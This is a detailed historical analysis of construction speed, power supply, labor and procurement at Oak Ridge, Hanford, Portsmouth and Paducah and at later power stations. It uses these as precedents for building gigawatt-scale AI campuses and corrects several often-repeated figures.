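K-25 was a gamble on unfinished technology, as Hanford's waste plant was decades later. Its barrier problem turned out to be solvable, but nobody could have counted on that. Unlike the waste plant, K-25 had a backup, because Groves had also paid for another way to get the uranium. A government that wanted to copy K-25's speed on an unproven technology would need to budget for a backup too, and at Oak Ridge the backup cost nearly as much as the plant. An AI campus built from familiar equipment shouldn't need anything comparable.

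All eight large generators in K-25's power house were running about three months before the plant made its first enriched uranium, so finishing the power house sooner would probably not have produced that uranium any earlier. The spare steam did prove very useful.

### How fast was S-50?

S-50 is deservedly known as the fastest built of the three plants, but the most impressive figure given for it, 69 days, is wrong or at least misplaced. The K-25 History Center says that the H. K. Ferguson Company broke ground on 6 July 1944 and completed the plant by Halloween, "just 69 days after starting construction", but 31 October is 117 days after 6 July.

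Sixty-nine days from 6 July is 13 September, so the figure probably measures the time from ground-breaking to the start of the first group of columns, and later writers applied it to the completion of the plant. The timing of the steam supply fits this reading, since S-50 took its steam from the K-25 power house and the Jones company installed the extra equipment for it in the boiler house in July and August.

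Sources also disagree about the deadline. The Nuclear Museum dates Groves's approval to late June 1944 and says that Ferguson had 90 days to build the plant, after 21 other firms had turned the job down. Gosling starts the 90 days on 27 September. That can't be right if construction began in July, and 27 June seems more likely.

It is also unclear whether S-50 was complete by Halloween. *The Manhattan Project* describes it as still "almost complete" in the winter of 1944–45. It is safest to say that S-50 delivered its first product to Y-12 within about four months of ground-breaking, and that Ferguson finished the rest of the plant later.

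Four months is still extraordinarily fast for a plant with 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high, but two slow parts of the job were already done. The Navy had spent three years researching the process and was building a pilot plant of 100 columns in Philadelphia, which Ferguson copied closely, arranging the columns in 21 racks of 102. S-50 could also use boilers that crews had been building for K-25 since the previous autumn. S-50's first product came about 17 months after crews broke ground on the power house. S-50 is a good example of how fast a builder can repeat a known unit when the energy supply already exists.

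### A quarter of a gigawatt

Many accounts, including Gosling's, say that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. The figure apparently comes from the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District. If it were true, Oak Ridge would have been a multi-gigawatt site in 1945 and by far the best precedent for an AI campus.

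It isn't true. The physicist Cameron Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checks it against the records:

1. The Army's official history puts the site's peak consumption at about 200 million kilowatt-hours, in August 1945.
2. August has 744 hours, so the average power was 200 million divided by 744, or about 269,000 kilowatts. That is 269 MW.
3. The country generated an average of about 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 1943 to 1945, or 22.7 billion a month.
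4. Oak Ridge's share was therefore 200 million divided by 22.7 billion, or about 0.9 percent.

The old figure is also impossible because the site's transmission equipment could deliver at most 310 MW, of which 200 MW was for Y-12. One-seventh of national generation would have averaged about 4.4 GW, some 14 times that limit.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the TVA, which supplied the site. The TVA's capacity was 2,507 MW in August 1945, and 310 MW is about one-eighth of that. This explanation of the error is a guess, but it gives a fraction close to Nichols's.

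Oak Ridge averaged 269 MW, nearly twice Colossus 1's 140 MW but less than a quarter of the 1.2 GW planned for Abilene. Several plants shared this power, with Y-12 using most of it. Y-12 took a long time to approach its allotment. It used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, an average of about 105 MW.

The project also didn't have to build all its own generation. TVA's capacity grew by about a gigawatt between November 1942 and August 1945, more than three times what Oak Ridge could draw. Like the aluminum smelters, the Oak Ridge plants went up quickly partly because a public agency was already expanding the power supply. The larger enrichment plants of the 1950s put much more strain on the grid.

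### What top priority meant

The project had the highest priority of the war, but its general rating was the same as that of other war construction. The Manhattan District's history of the priorities program (1947) explains that officials kept it there because a higher rating would have attracted attention. The rating was AA-3 in July 1942 and didn't reach AA-1 until July 1944.

The District's main advantage was its power to make exceptions to the normal procurement rules. From 26 September 1942, nine days after Groves took over, it could assign the top priority rating, AAA, to any order that wouldn't arrive in time under a lower rating. In 1943 it also gained first priority in its category for machine tools, and permission to buy them without the War Production Board's usual prior review.

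When a rating wasn't enough, the board could issue a directive to a particular manufacturer. A directive could insert an order into the production schedule, or take goods already scheduled for one war program and give them to another. The project obtained hundreds of these, including one for a plant owned by Allis-Chalmers, which made equipment for Y-12. When a directive moved the project forward in a full schedule, another customer had to wait. Directives are probably the closest model for getting transformers or turbines early in a modern emergency program, and they would delay other customers too.

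Even with the District's priority ratings, shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators seriously threatened Groves's deadline at Y-12. The ratings also could not speed up delivery of the diffusion barrier, because nobody yet knew how to make it.

The District also tried to avoid waiting for scarce materials and equipment where it could. Copper was so scarce that the District borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind Y-12's magnets and make their electrical connections. K-25's builders took water-treatment equipment from an abandoned ordnance works and laid the railroad with surplus materials. For the rail bridge over Poplar Creek, they cleaned up a second-hand steel span that had been lying in a Chicago rail yard for years.

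## Hanford, 1943–1945

While contractors at Oak Ridge enriched uranium, the Manhattan Project was trying to make plutonium, another bomb material. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but a reactor can make it by exposing uranium to neutrons. In December 1942 the Army persuaded the chemical company DuPont to take on full-scale production, and in January 1943 it chose a site at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State.

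DuPont had good reason to be reluctant. By September 1943, six months into construction, researchers had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium in total, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* (1943), in which the government and DuPont described the planned works. DuPont was supposed to make about a pound a day. Its pilot reactor at Oak Ridge would have only 0.4 percent of the capacity of one Hanford reactor, and the company had to design both at once, so it could learn little from running the pilot first.

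At Hanford, DuPont and its subcontractors built three reactors (B, D and F) and three chemical plants to separate plutonium from the used fuel. They also built a fuel factory, a construction camp for about 50,000 people and a permanent town, Richland. The work lasted from March 1943 to March 1945 and cost about $348 million.

### 750 MW of heat

The three reactors were each rated at 250 MW of heat, or 750 MW in total. Operators pumped river water through each reactor once to carry the heat away. At the planned flow of about 30,000 gallons a minute per reactor, 250 MW would warm the water by roughly 32°C.

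A power station producing that much heat would generate about 250 MW of electricity, around a fifth of what Abilene is due to use. But a 1.2 GW campus has to remove more heat than the three wartime reactors combined, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat.

Hanford could power its pumps without waiting for new dams because the site lay beside the transmission line between the Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams. Crews built a loop from a substation on the site's western edge. A few seconds without water could have caused a disaster, so engineers backed up the electric pumps with steam-driven ones.

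### How long did B Reactor take?

B Reactor reached criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustained itself, on 26 September 1944. How long this took depends on which of at least seven starting points is used.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to criticality |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont accepts the job | 21 December 1942 | 21 months |
| Army approves the site | January 1943 | About 20 months |
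| Construction starts at Hanford | March 1943 | About 18 months |
| Construction of B Reactor starts | 7 June 1943 | 15½ months |
| Crews break ground for B's water plant | 27 August 1943 | 13 months |
| Surveyors stake out the reactor building | 10 October 1943 | 11½ months |
| Crews start on the reactor itself | February 1944 | 7 to 8 months |

The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor* gives the June date. Atomic Archive's *Hanford Takes Shape* gives the August date, and counting from August produces the often-repeated figure of thirteen months. That is a fair figure for building the reactor and its water supply, but it leaves out the eight months before that, when DuPont organized its staff, the designers started work, and the Army acquired the land and began building a camp. For a government starting from nothing, 21 months is the better guide.

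After reaching criticality, B Reactor produced its first plutonium in November 1944 but did not reach its full output of 250 MW until February 1945, about 26 months after DuPont took the job.

Crews finished the reactor's base and most of its shield by mid-May 1944, spent another month stacking the graphite and fitting the top shield, and then took two months to install the pipes, wiring and instruments. More workers would not have helped much at this point, because there was so little room around the reactor. The only way to use extra people was to add shifts, according to the Manhattan District's construction history.

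A separation plant wasn't needed until about five months after its reactor started, because DuPont expected to leave the uranium in the reactor for three months and then store it under water for two more, until it was less radioactive. In summer 1943, when DuPont was short of workers and drawings, it stopped work on the separation plants and moved the crews to B Reactor. At the end of the year, the area that would contain two of the plants was only 3 percent complete, but crews finished it in December 1944, in time for the first fuel.

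### Ordering before the drawings were ready

DuPont's designers had issued fewer than a fifth of the drawings for the separation areas by the end of September 1943. The buyers ordered without waiting for the rest, so suppliers started months earlier than they otherwise would have.

DuPont ordered special stainless steel plate, tubing and bars for the separation plants from three steel companies several months before it released the equipment designs. Manufacturers normally order metal only after they receive the drawings and work out what they need. Here the metal was ready when the drawings came, which the Manhattan District estimated saved at least three to four months. The risk was small because DuPont knew it would need a great deal of this steel, even if it did not yet know the shape of every tank.

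The buyers also often divided orders for similar items among several suppliers so that no one factory could hold up the whole delivery. Where no single company had the right machines, one did part of the fabrication, another continued it and a third assembled the parts. DuPont also paid premiums for overtime and Sunday work. The largest, about $100,000, went to two California pipe fabricators, which agreed in return to make the pieces in the order the crews needed them.

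DuPont placed about 47,000 purchase orders, worth $147.6 million, and an appendix to the Manhattan District history sorts them by the reason for choosing each supplier. DuPont chose suppliers for lowest price in 43 percent of the orders and for early delivery in 11 percent. It also chose suppliers to expedite procurement in about 80 percent of a large miscellaneous group. Together, these figures suggest that speed was the main reason in about a third of all orders, which is less often than price, even though the project had first call on scarce goods.

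In early 1944, DuPont moved some of its designers from its headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, to Hanford. They could approve minor changes there, so crews did not have to wait for an answer from Wilmington.

Even so, the B Reactor building was finished three weeks late because equipment for handling materials had not arrived. One late item, the elevator cab for the face of the reactor where used fuel came out, had needed long testing. To save a few days, the shippers fitted a freight car with the couplings and hoses it needed to travel in a passenger train.

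### Finding 45,000 workers

Labor was a harder problem than materials. Few people lived near Hanford, and the shipyards and aircraft plants of the Northwest had already hired most of the available workers. Recruiters interviewed 262,040 people across 47 states and hired 94,307 of them, at an average cost of about $52 each. The workforce peaked at 45,090 in June 1944, so DuPont and its subcontractors had to hire about two people for every job at the peak.

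About half of the workers who quit or were dismissed had been at Hanford for four weeks or less. The desert camp offered little to do, and departures jumped after each dust storm, so workers called the dust "termination powder". Conditions were poor partly because managers had put off building all but the most basic facilities in the camp to get the plant started. That did little harm while the camp was small, but as it grew they had to add theaters, taverns, a bowling alley and a swimming beach to keep people from leaving.

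The recruiters tried many schemes, with mixed results:

- From November 1943, a worker with good attendance got his train fare back after four months and his fare home after seven. The number of arrivals rose immediately.
- Interviewers rode trains in Canada looking for Americans on their way home from war projects there and in Alaska. They gave up after about two months.
- A campaign to hire Spanish-speaking workers in the Southwest brought in 54 people in three months.
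- Under an agreement with the electricians' union, employers lent 233 electricians and 89 linemen for 90 days and kept their seniority for them.
- The Army released 198 plumbers from active service to work at Hanford as civilians.

The last two schemes supplied few people, but these were skilled workers, the main shortage by 1944. Pipe fitters were the scarcest. Unions also let boilermakers and machinists do pipe fitting, and the Manhattan District doubted that the job would have finished on schedule without such concessions. The project lost only about 0.01 percent of working hours to strikes and other stoppages.

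Managers got more labor from the existing workforce by extending the standard week from 48 hours to 54 in September 1943. Absenteeism fell from 9.8 percent to 6.9 percent during an eight-week contest between the trades that autumn, and kept falling in 1944.

The housing and the plant needed the same carpenters and plumbers. Crews finished four barracks a week at first and ten a week later, but this drew so many people away from the reactors that DuPont started buying prefabricated plywood huts instead in January 1944. The huts eventually housed about 10,000 workers.

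### What a faster schedule cost in labor

In January 1944 General Groves had to decide how far apart in time to finish Hanford's three operating units, each built around a reactor. Nichols (1944), the Manhattan District's commander, set out the choices in a memorandum, using figures from a DuPont manager's notes. Hanford had 31,500 workers at the time.

| Gap between first and second, then second and third | First to third | Workers needed | Extra workers |
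|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, 4 months | 8 months | 38,000 | 6,500 |
| 2 months, 6 months | 8 months | 40,000 | 8,500 |
| 3 months, 3 months | 6 months | 42,000 | 10,500 |
| 2 months, 4 months | 6 months | 44,000 | 12,500 |
| 2 months, 2 months | 4 months | 48,000 | 16,500 |

Each additional month saved required more workers than the one before. With the units evenly spaced, cutting the time between the first and third units from eight months to six took 4,000 more workers, or 2,000 for each month saved. Cutting it from six months to four took another 6,000, or 3,000 a month. On the six-month schedule, finishing the second unit a month earlier took 2,000 more workers, with no change to when the third unit was finished.

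The fastest schedule called for a workforce 26 percent larger than the slowest, but the larger workforce would have finished sooner, so the total amount of work was not necessarily 26 percent greater. Nichols thought the extra housing would cost about as much as DuPont would save by closing its construction organization earlier. If he was right, the faster schedule would have added little to the total cost, and the choice depended on whether recruiters could find enough workers.

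At Hanford's overall rate of hiring, raising the peak workforce by 10,000 would have required about 21,000 more hires and 58,000 more interviews. The extra recruiting would have cost only about $1.1 million, but recruiters were already missing their targets. Nichols said the estimates had gone up partly because having too few workers early on had left more to do later.

The benefit was also modest. Nichols included a forecast of how many "units" of product Hanford would deliver within 21 months of the first reactor's completion. A unit was presumably the plutonium for one bomb. If a unit was 12 kilograms, the fastest schedule gave ten and both the 2–4 and 2–6 schedules gave nine. If it was 18 kilograms, the fastest schedule gave seven and the other two gave six. The fastest schedule would therefore have needed 4,000 more workers than the 2–4 schedule to produce one more unit.

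Nichols still recommended the fastest schedule, with 2–4 as the fallback, but the project seems to have used the fallback. DuPont's operating staff asked for B Reactor in mid-August 1944, D in October and F in February 1945, with gaps of two and four months. The peak of 45,090 workers was also close to the 44,000 in the table.

### Xenon and the spare tubes

B Reactor ran at significant power for only a few hours before its output began to fall. It had shut down by the evening of 27 September, and the next day it restarted by itself.

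The physicists soon worked out that the cause was xenon-135, a gas that builds up in a running reactor as other fission products decay. It absorbs neutrons extremely well, and it absorbed too many for the chain reaction to continue. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, which is why the reactor recovered once it had stopped. But the reactor would have stopped again each time the operators raised the power, long before it reached 250 MW.

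A year earlier, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* had warned that by-products might "poison" a reactor and prevent it from making useful amounts of plutonium. But nobody had known which by-product would do this or how strong the effect would be.

A margin that DuPont had built in for errors of this kind saved the reactor. The physicists' design had about 1,500 horizontal tubes for uranium fuel, arranged in a rough circle. DuPont's engineers did not fully trust the calculations, so they added 504 tubes in the corners of the graphite block, for a total of 2,004. Filling the extra tubes with uranium supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon.

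The spare tubes had to be built in from the start. A reactor's materials become radioactive once it has run, and the memorandum warned that this might make the reactor impossible to modify without a long wait. With only 1,500 tubes, DuPont might have had to run all three reactors at a fraction of their capacity or build new ones. Even with the spare tubes, B Reactor took more than four months to go from criticality to full power.

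The extra tubes added to the construction work, since each needed its own path through the graphite and shielding, in a structure where some parts had to fit to within five-thousandths of an inch. But they cost much less than the backup for K-25's missing barrier. DuPont's engineers could add useful spare capacity because they had a fair idea of how the design might fail and could guess that a reactor might need more fuel. No amount of spare capacity at K-25 would have replaced the barrier.

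### Who paid for the speed

In early 1943 the government told about 1,500 residents of Hanford, White Bluffs, Richland and the surrounding area to leave, and gave landowners between 30 and 90 days, according to the National Park Service. Many landowners thought the Army's offers were too low and went to court. Colonel Franklin Matthias, the officer in charge of the site, chose to settle because time mattered more than money. The Army also barred the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Wanapum peoples from land they had long used.

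The camp was segregated by race, though DuPont's contract prohibited discrimination. According to the Manhattan District, the races lived together at first, and Black workers then asked for separate housing. Its own construction records make this hard to believe, because they list the first barracks, begun in April 1943, as housing for white men. Crews began separate barracks for Black men that June. Black workers mostly got low-skilled construction jobs. Outside the camp, they had to live in east Pasco, where much of the housing was substandard and basic city services were missing.

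Hanford's largest cost came later, from its waste. Separating plutonium leaves highly radioactive liquid, which the wartime builders stored in underground steel tanks without a permanent way to dispose of it. That saved time in 1944, and operators kept adding tanks through the Cold War. About 56 million gallons of waste are now in 177 tanks, some of which have leaked. The glass plant that GAO criticized is meant to treat this waste.

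In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the site's cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Most of the contamination comes from the four decades of production after the war, so the wartime project accounts for only part of that cost. Even the lower figure is about a thousand times what Hanford cost to build, or roughly 60 times after adjusting for inflation.

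## Uranium plants and their power stations, 1950–1956

Oak Ridge drew an average of 269 MW in August 1945, its busiest month of the war. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program, began building a single plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. That plant would need 1,800 MW, almost seven times as much. The AEC was already building another large plant near Paducah, Kentucky.

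Both plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, as K-25 had. The commission feared running out of enrichment capacity because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, President Truman had decided to develop thermonuclear weapons, and American troops were fighting in Korea.

These plants are the closest historical match to an AI campus. A diffusion plant has long, plain halls of thousands of similar machines, which run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Like the largest AI campuses, Portsmouth needed more power than the local grid could spare, so it needed its own power stations. The government now wants AI campuses on some of the same sites.

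### Choosing Portsmouth

The commission asked its Oak Ridge staff to start planning a third diffusion plant in June 1951 and began a nationwide search for a site that October, according to the Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017). The site had to be at least 150 miles from both Oak Ridge and Paducah as a precaution against attack. It also needed flat land, workers, and plenty of water and electricity.

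By December, Stone & Webster, the firm that had built Y-12, had narrowed the search to seven areas. The commission planned to have new power stations built for the plant whichever area it chose. But only the three areas along the Ohio River had enough existing power to run the plant until those stations were ready.

Louisville dropped out after local businesses and civic groups protested. Cincinnati became the favorite, but the unions at the nearby Fernald uranium plant were in a pay dispute and had stopped work by late July 1952. The unions at Portsmouth wanted the jobs and offered the commission favorable terms. The surveyors had ranked Portsmouth a weak third because of its poor roads and distance from any large city, but the commission announced on 12 August that it would build there.

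Truman had authorized the plant and its funding on 15 July, and the site was chosen only four weeks later. The search for a site had taken ten months, nearly all of it during the wait for Congress.

### Forty months to full operation

The construction contractor, Peter Kiewit Sons', broke ground on 18 November 1952. Production began in 1954, and the commission announced on 20 March 1956 that the plant was in full operation, according to the Department of Energy's *Historic American Engineering Record for Selected Processing and Support Facilities* (2022).

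| Start of the clock | Date | Time to full operation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning starts | June 1951 | 57 months |
| Truman authorizes the plant | 15 July 1952 | 44 months |
| AEC announces the site | 12 August 1952 | 43 months |
| Kiewit breaks ground | 18 November 1952 | 40 months |

This was about six months ahead of a four-year schedule, which must therefore have started around the time the commission chose the site. Under the power contract, the site was to draw only 27 MW until mid-August 1954 and 102 MW after that, so production probably began in the second half of that year, 21 to 25 months after ground-breaking.

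The plant had three main buildings, and the smallest covered 29 acres. Its construction dates show where the time went.

| Work on the smallest process building | Start | Finish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | July 1953 | February 1954 | 7 months |
| Steel frame | September 1953 | April 1954 | 7 months |
| Roof | December 1953 | May 1954 | 5 months |
| Siding | December 1953 | June 1954 | 6 months |
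| Upper floor | January 1954 | July 1954 | 6 months |
| Process equipment | March 1954 | February 1956 | 23 months |

These six jobs would have taken about 54 months if done one after another, but overlapping them cut this to 31. Kiewit's subcontractors worked along the building from north to south, with each crew starting before the one ahead had reached the far end, and the plant's operating company began installing the process equipment before the siding was finished. The shell took about a year. Installing the equipment took almost twice as long because the building held 2,340 stages, each with its own compressor, motor and converter (the vessel that contains the barrier). Putting up the walls faster would have saved little time unless the equipment had also arrived sooner.

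Kiewit started production before a whole building was finished. The planners divided the process equipment into units that could run separately, and each was to start as soon as it was ready, while construction continued elsewhere in the building. Data-center developers do much the same when they open a campus one hall at a time.

### Work hours per megawatt

Construction took 69 million hours of work and employed 22,500 people at its peak in 1954. Over 40 months at 40 hours a week, that is an average of about 10,000 workers, less than half the peak.

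To convert this into work hours per megawatt, we estimate the plant's own load at 1,800 MW. The power contract has the plant's demand leveling off at that figure. The plant's dedicated power stations were meant to generate 2,200 MW, from 11 units of 200 MW each, but TIME reported when they were being financed that the commission would use 1,800 MW and private customers would buy the rest. The Department of Energy's engineering record also gives 2,200 MW, as the most the two switchyards could supply.

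1. Using the planned load, 69 million hours divided by 1,800 MW is about 38,000 hours per megawatt.
2. Using the switchyards' capacity, 69 million divided by 2,200 is about 31,000.
3. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so 38,000 hours is 19 years of work for one person.

At the first rate, a 1 GW site would take 38 million work-hours. Finishing it in a year would require an average of 19,000 workers, and many more at the peak. A data center could well need fewer hours, because its crews don't have to weld miles of nickel-lined pipe and keep every joint spotless. But the Portsmouth figure appears to leave out the people who built the power stations and those who made the compressors in factories elsewhere.

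Portsmouth's average pace was similar to that of today's AI campuses. If the plant was drawing 1,800 MW by March 1956, it had added about 1.5 MW a day since ground-breaking. If it reached that load only in November 1956, as expected under the power contract, it added about 1.2 MW a day. Colossus 1 added 1.1 MW a day, and the planned rate for Abilene was 1.6 MW a day.

The plant cost $750 million, against an estimate of $1.2 billion. Part of the difference may reflect a cautious estimate, since Congress voted the money before anyone knew where the plant would be. The $750 million also seems to exclude the power stations, which a separate company financed.

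### Cooling 1,800 MW

Each process building had cooling towers, and together the towers evaporated 20 million gallons of water a day. This gives a rough check on the plant's power use:

1. Twenty million gallons is about 76 million kilograms of water.
2. Evaporating a kilogram takes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so the towers removed about 180 million megajoules a day.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, which makes the average about 2,100 megajoules per second, or 2,100 MW.

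That is between the planned load and the switchyards' capacity, about as close as can be expected from such a round number. The commission also needed a river to replace the water the towers evaporated. The pumping station on the Scioto could supply 40 million gallons a day, twice the amount lost.

### Power before the power stations

Fifteen private utilities agreed to supply the plant's power together. They formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) on 1 October 1952, and it signed a 25-year contract with the commission two weeks later. OVEC built two coal-fired stations, Kyger Creek in Ohio, with five units and a rated capacity of 1,086 MW, and Clifty Creek in Indiana, with six units and 1,304 MW. Each unit had a capacity of about 217 MW. The two stations were the largest power plants that private industry had ever built, according to OVEC's page on Kyger Creek.

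The uranium plant started production in 1954, but neither station ran until 1955. Until its own units were ready, OVEC was to deliver up to 465 MW of "interim power" from the existing stations of the utilities that sponsored it, under a contract that Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.6* reproduces with its later amendments.

| Date | Planned demand | Planned source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1953 | 1.5 MW | Existing stations |
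| July 1954 | 27 MW | Existing stations |
| 15 August 1954 | 102 MW | Existing stations |
| 1 February 1955 | 457 MW | Existing stations could still supply all of it |
| 1 March 1955 | 517 MW | Existing stations plus OVEC's first new capacity |
| 1 December 1955 | 1,174 MW | Mostly OVEC's new units |
| 1 November 1956 | 1,800 MW | OVEC's 11 units |

The interim limit was thus just high enough to cover planned demand through February 1955. By 1 March, planned demand exceeded the limit by 52 MW, so at least one new unit had to be running by then.

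The interim power alone could have met one and a half times the demand of Oak Ridge, or three times that of Colossus 1. No single utility had to supply all of it. The contract gave each company a share of the venture, from 1.5 to 15.2 percent. If they divided the interim power in the same proportions, their contributions would have ranged from about 7 MW to about 71 MW.

The transmission lines had to come first because in 1954 they could carry power from the old stations, and later from the new ones. OVEC aimed to have the first line ready on 1 August 1954, two weeks before demand was due to jump, and a second in October. The lines ran at 330,000 volts, equal to the highest voltage then in use in the United States, and could carry 1,000 MW per circuit over 50 to 75 miles. The plant's first switchyard was just as urgent, and Kiewit's subcontractors finished it ahead of schedule in November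 1954.

Without interim power, the first production units would have had to wait at least four or five months for a generator. Interim power would have saved more time if the stations had been finished late, because much of the plant could still have started. An AI developer could similarly take grid power for the first halls while it builds generation for the rest, but only where the surrounding utilities have power to spare. The commission checked for spare power before it chose the Portsmouth site.

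The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) also built the stations quickly. According to its summary of its plants, five of Clifty Creek's units began operating in 1955 and the sixth in 1956. If both stations were complete by some time in 1956, OVEC added 2,390 MW at an average of 1.6 to 2 MW a day from the signing of the contract. One reason for this speed was surely that it built the same unit eleven times.

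### How the contract paid for the stations

Like the wartime aircraft manufacturers, OVEC's owners risked being left with capacity nobody needed, because no ordinary customer in southern Ohio would have taken 1,800 MW if the commission had closed its plant.

The 25-year contract removed most of that risk. The commission agreed to pay for the capacity it reserved as well as the energy it used. The amended contract bases the capacity charge on OVEC's actual costs and requires the government to pay cancellation costs if it leaves early. OVEC could also sell its owners any power the plant didn't need.

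With that guarantee, the owners had to put in less than 5 percent of the planned funding. They pooled $20 million, and OVEC planned to borrow the other $420 million from banks, insurers and pension funds. Construction started with the $20 million, before OVEC had sold the bonds.

The government owned the uranium plant, as it had owned the Defense Plant Corporation's factories, but left the power stations to private companies. A long contract with a creditworthy customer made government ownership of the stations unnecessary and let the utilities use their own engineers and existing networks.

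The commission also promised to help OVEC get priority for scarce equipment. It promised the same help for the utilities' own stations and lines where it thought they were necessary for interim power. Without this promise, OVEC might have had the money for its turbines but waited longer for manufacturers to supply them.

### Paducah

Paducah was the more urgent project, and the commission chose its site much faster. It considered only land the government already owned, and on 18 October 1950 it approved a former explosives plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Paducah Background*.

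The same page dates the start of construction to October 1951, first production to 1952 and completion to 1954. If the October 1951 date is right, the plant was producing within 15 months of the start of construction. But the page also gives 1952 as the year the site was constructed, while the Department's history of Portsmouth gives 1951. The approval date is more reliable. First production came 14 to 27 months after approval and completion 38 to 51 months after, depending on the month in which each occurred.

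The TVA built the Shawnee coal station nearby, largely to supply the plant. It authorized the first four units on 6 January 1951, and the first began operating 27 months later, on 9 April 1953, according to TVA's *Shawnee Fossil Plant*. The tenth was operating by October 1956. A group of private utilities built a second station across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois.

Paducah therefore also started production before Shawnee could supply it. Its first power presumably came from the existing grid, as Portsmouth's did two years later.

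Paducah is often described as a 3,000 MW plant, which would make it much larger than Portsmouth, but two sources that give this figure don't show that the plant drew that much power in the 1950s. *Paducah Background* gives it as the power used during peak enrichment, with no year. The Department of Energy's *Downsizing 'Atomic City'* (2021) gives it as the most that the plant's four switchyards could support.

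The plant probably did not draw 3,000 MW in 1954, when it was complete but Shawnee wasn't. Shawnee's nine remaining units have a summer capacity of 1,206 MW today, so all ten would supply only about 1,340 MW at the same rating per unit. The plant may have come closer to 3,000 MW after later upgrades. For comparisons of build speed, it is safer to treat 3,000 MW as an upper limit on the power the site could eventually draw.

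### Building a familiar process

K-25's builders had put up steel before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier. By the time Kiewit broke ground at Portsmouth, K-25 had been running for seven years, so the designers knew the process worked and could concentrate on scaling it up. Portsmouth had nearly 800 fewer stages than the expanded Oak Ridge plant but roughly the same capacity.

They also reused many designs. Portsmouth's 4,080 stages came in only five sizes, and the smallest process building in effect combined the diffusion equipment of K-25 and its neighbor K-27. This reuse made it practical to prefabricate more than 100,000 pipe assemblies. Workers cleaned the pipes in chemical vats and sealed the ends until welders were ready, since even a little dirt or moisture could react with the uranium gas and clog the system.

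Other measures were simpler. One concrete plant on the site supplied every contractor, and crews installed the buildings' permanent overhead cranes early to use them during construction. On-site weather forecasters warned contractors when to cover fresh concrete.

Experienced contractors helped, though not everyone at Portsmouth had worked in enrichment. Union Carbide operated both Oak Ridge and Paducah, according to a later GAO report, but the commission chose Goodyear, a tire manufacturer, to operate Portsmouth. Goodyear assigned 28 of its key staff to set up a subsidiary for the job. Kiewit, one of the country's largest builders, had a good record on government work. Eight engineering firms shared the design, which ran to about 68,000 drawings.

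Although the process was proven, repeated strikes and a housing shortage delayed Paducah, so the commission paid close attention to unions when it chose the third site, Portsmouth. Portsmouth had less labor trouble, but Teamsters picketed it in September 1954. Labor disputes, scheduling conflicts and bad weather together delayed one small storage building there by 196 days.

Some of the housing at Portsmouth also came too late to help much. The federal housing agency didn't award the contract to install 400 trailers at nearby Waverly until April 1954, a month before construction employment peaked, and it awarded a contract for 150 more in June. Most trailers in the area were privately owned, about 3,700 of them at the peak. The government had emptied and closed its temporary housing at Waverly by September 1955.

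### How much of the country's power?

The historian Richard Rhodes writes in *Dark Sun* that the commission was using 6.7 percent of American electricity by 1957. That figure covers the whole agency, including its plutonium reactors, so enrichment's share must have been somewhat lower.

The 6.7 percent figure also needs checking, because the famous one-seventh figure for wartime Oak Ridge was wrong by a factor of about 16. Running around the clock at 1,800 MW, Portsmouth would use 15.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 5.8 percent of average annual US generation from 1943 to 1945. National generation had grown a great deal by 1957, but Portsmouth was only one of three enrichment sites, so 6.7 percent is at least plausible.

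Rhodes estimates that the new production complexes also required more than 11 percent of the country's annual nickel production and 34 percent of its stainless steel.

In 1976 Congress authorized an addition to the Portsmouth diffusion plant, but by then power for a diffusion plant had become difficult to get, according to LegiStorm's *Benefits and Risks*, a summary of the GAO report. In 1977 the president chose a gas centrifuge plant instead. The government canceled that project in 1985, before it reached full production, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*.

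## Fast-built power stations, from French reactors to Egypt's gas plants

The utilities behind Portsmouth saved time by building the same coal unit eleven times. France later did much the same with nuclear reactors, and Egypt with gas plants, on a far bigger scale. Japan in 2011 and South Australia in 2017 couldn't wait years for power, so they looked for machines that could start generating within months.

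### How long a large power station takes

Most large gas stations today are combined-cycle plants. A gas turbine, which works much like a jet engine, drives one generator, and its hot exhaust boils water into steam that drives a second turbine. A 1,200 MW block typically takes about 30 months to build, according to Siemens' *Completion of world's largest combined cycle power plants in record time* (2018). Nuclear plants take six to eight years on average worldwide, and the newest American one, Vogtle in Georgia, took about 14, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The TVA took 27 months to start the first unit of its Shawnee coal plant, but that was an urgent government project, so ordinary coal stations may well have taken longer.

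Epoch AI also found that the most recent American stations above 3 GW took around five years, but it could find only two dating from after 2000, Manatee and West County in Florida, and the five-year figure is based on West County alone. That plant's owner had a construction permit in March 2006 and finished the third and last unit by July 2011, 64 months later.

Those 64 months cover two consecutive projects. The utility, Florida Power & Light, originally planned two units at West County. It applied to add a third after state regulators rejected a 1,960 MW coal plant near the Everglades in July 2007, according to Power Magazine's *Top Plant*. The approval dates below come from the Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *West County Energy Center*.

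| Unit (about 1,200 MW each) | State approval | Construction starts | In service | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 December 2006 | February 2007 | August 2009 | 30 months |
| 2 | 26 December 2006 | February 2007 | November 2009 | 33 months |
| 3 | 17 November 2008 | February 2009 | By July 2011 | About 29 months |

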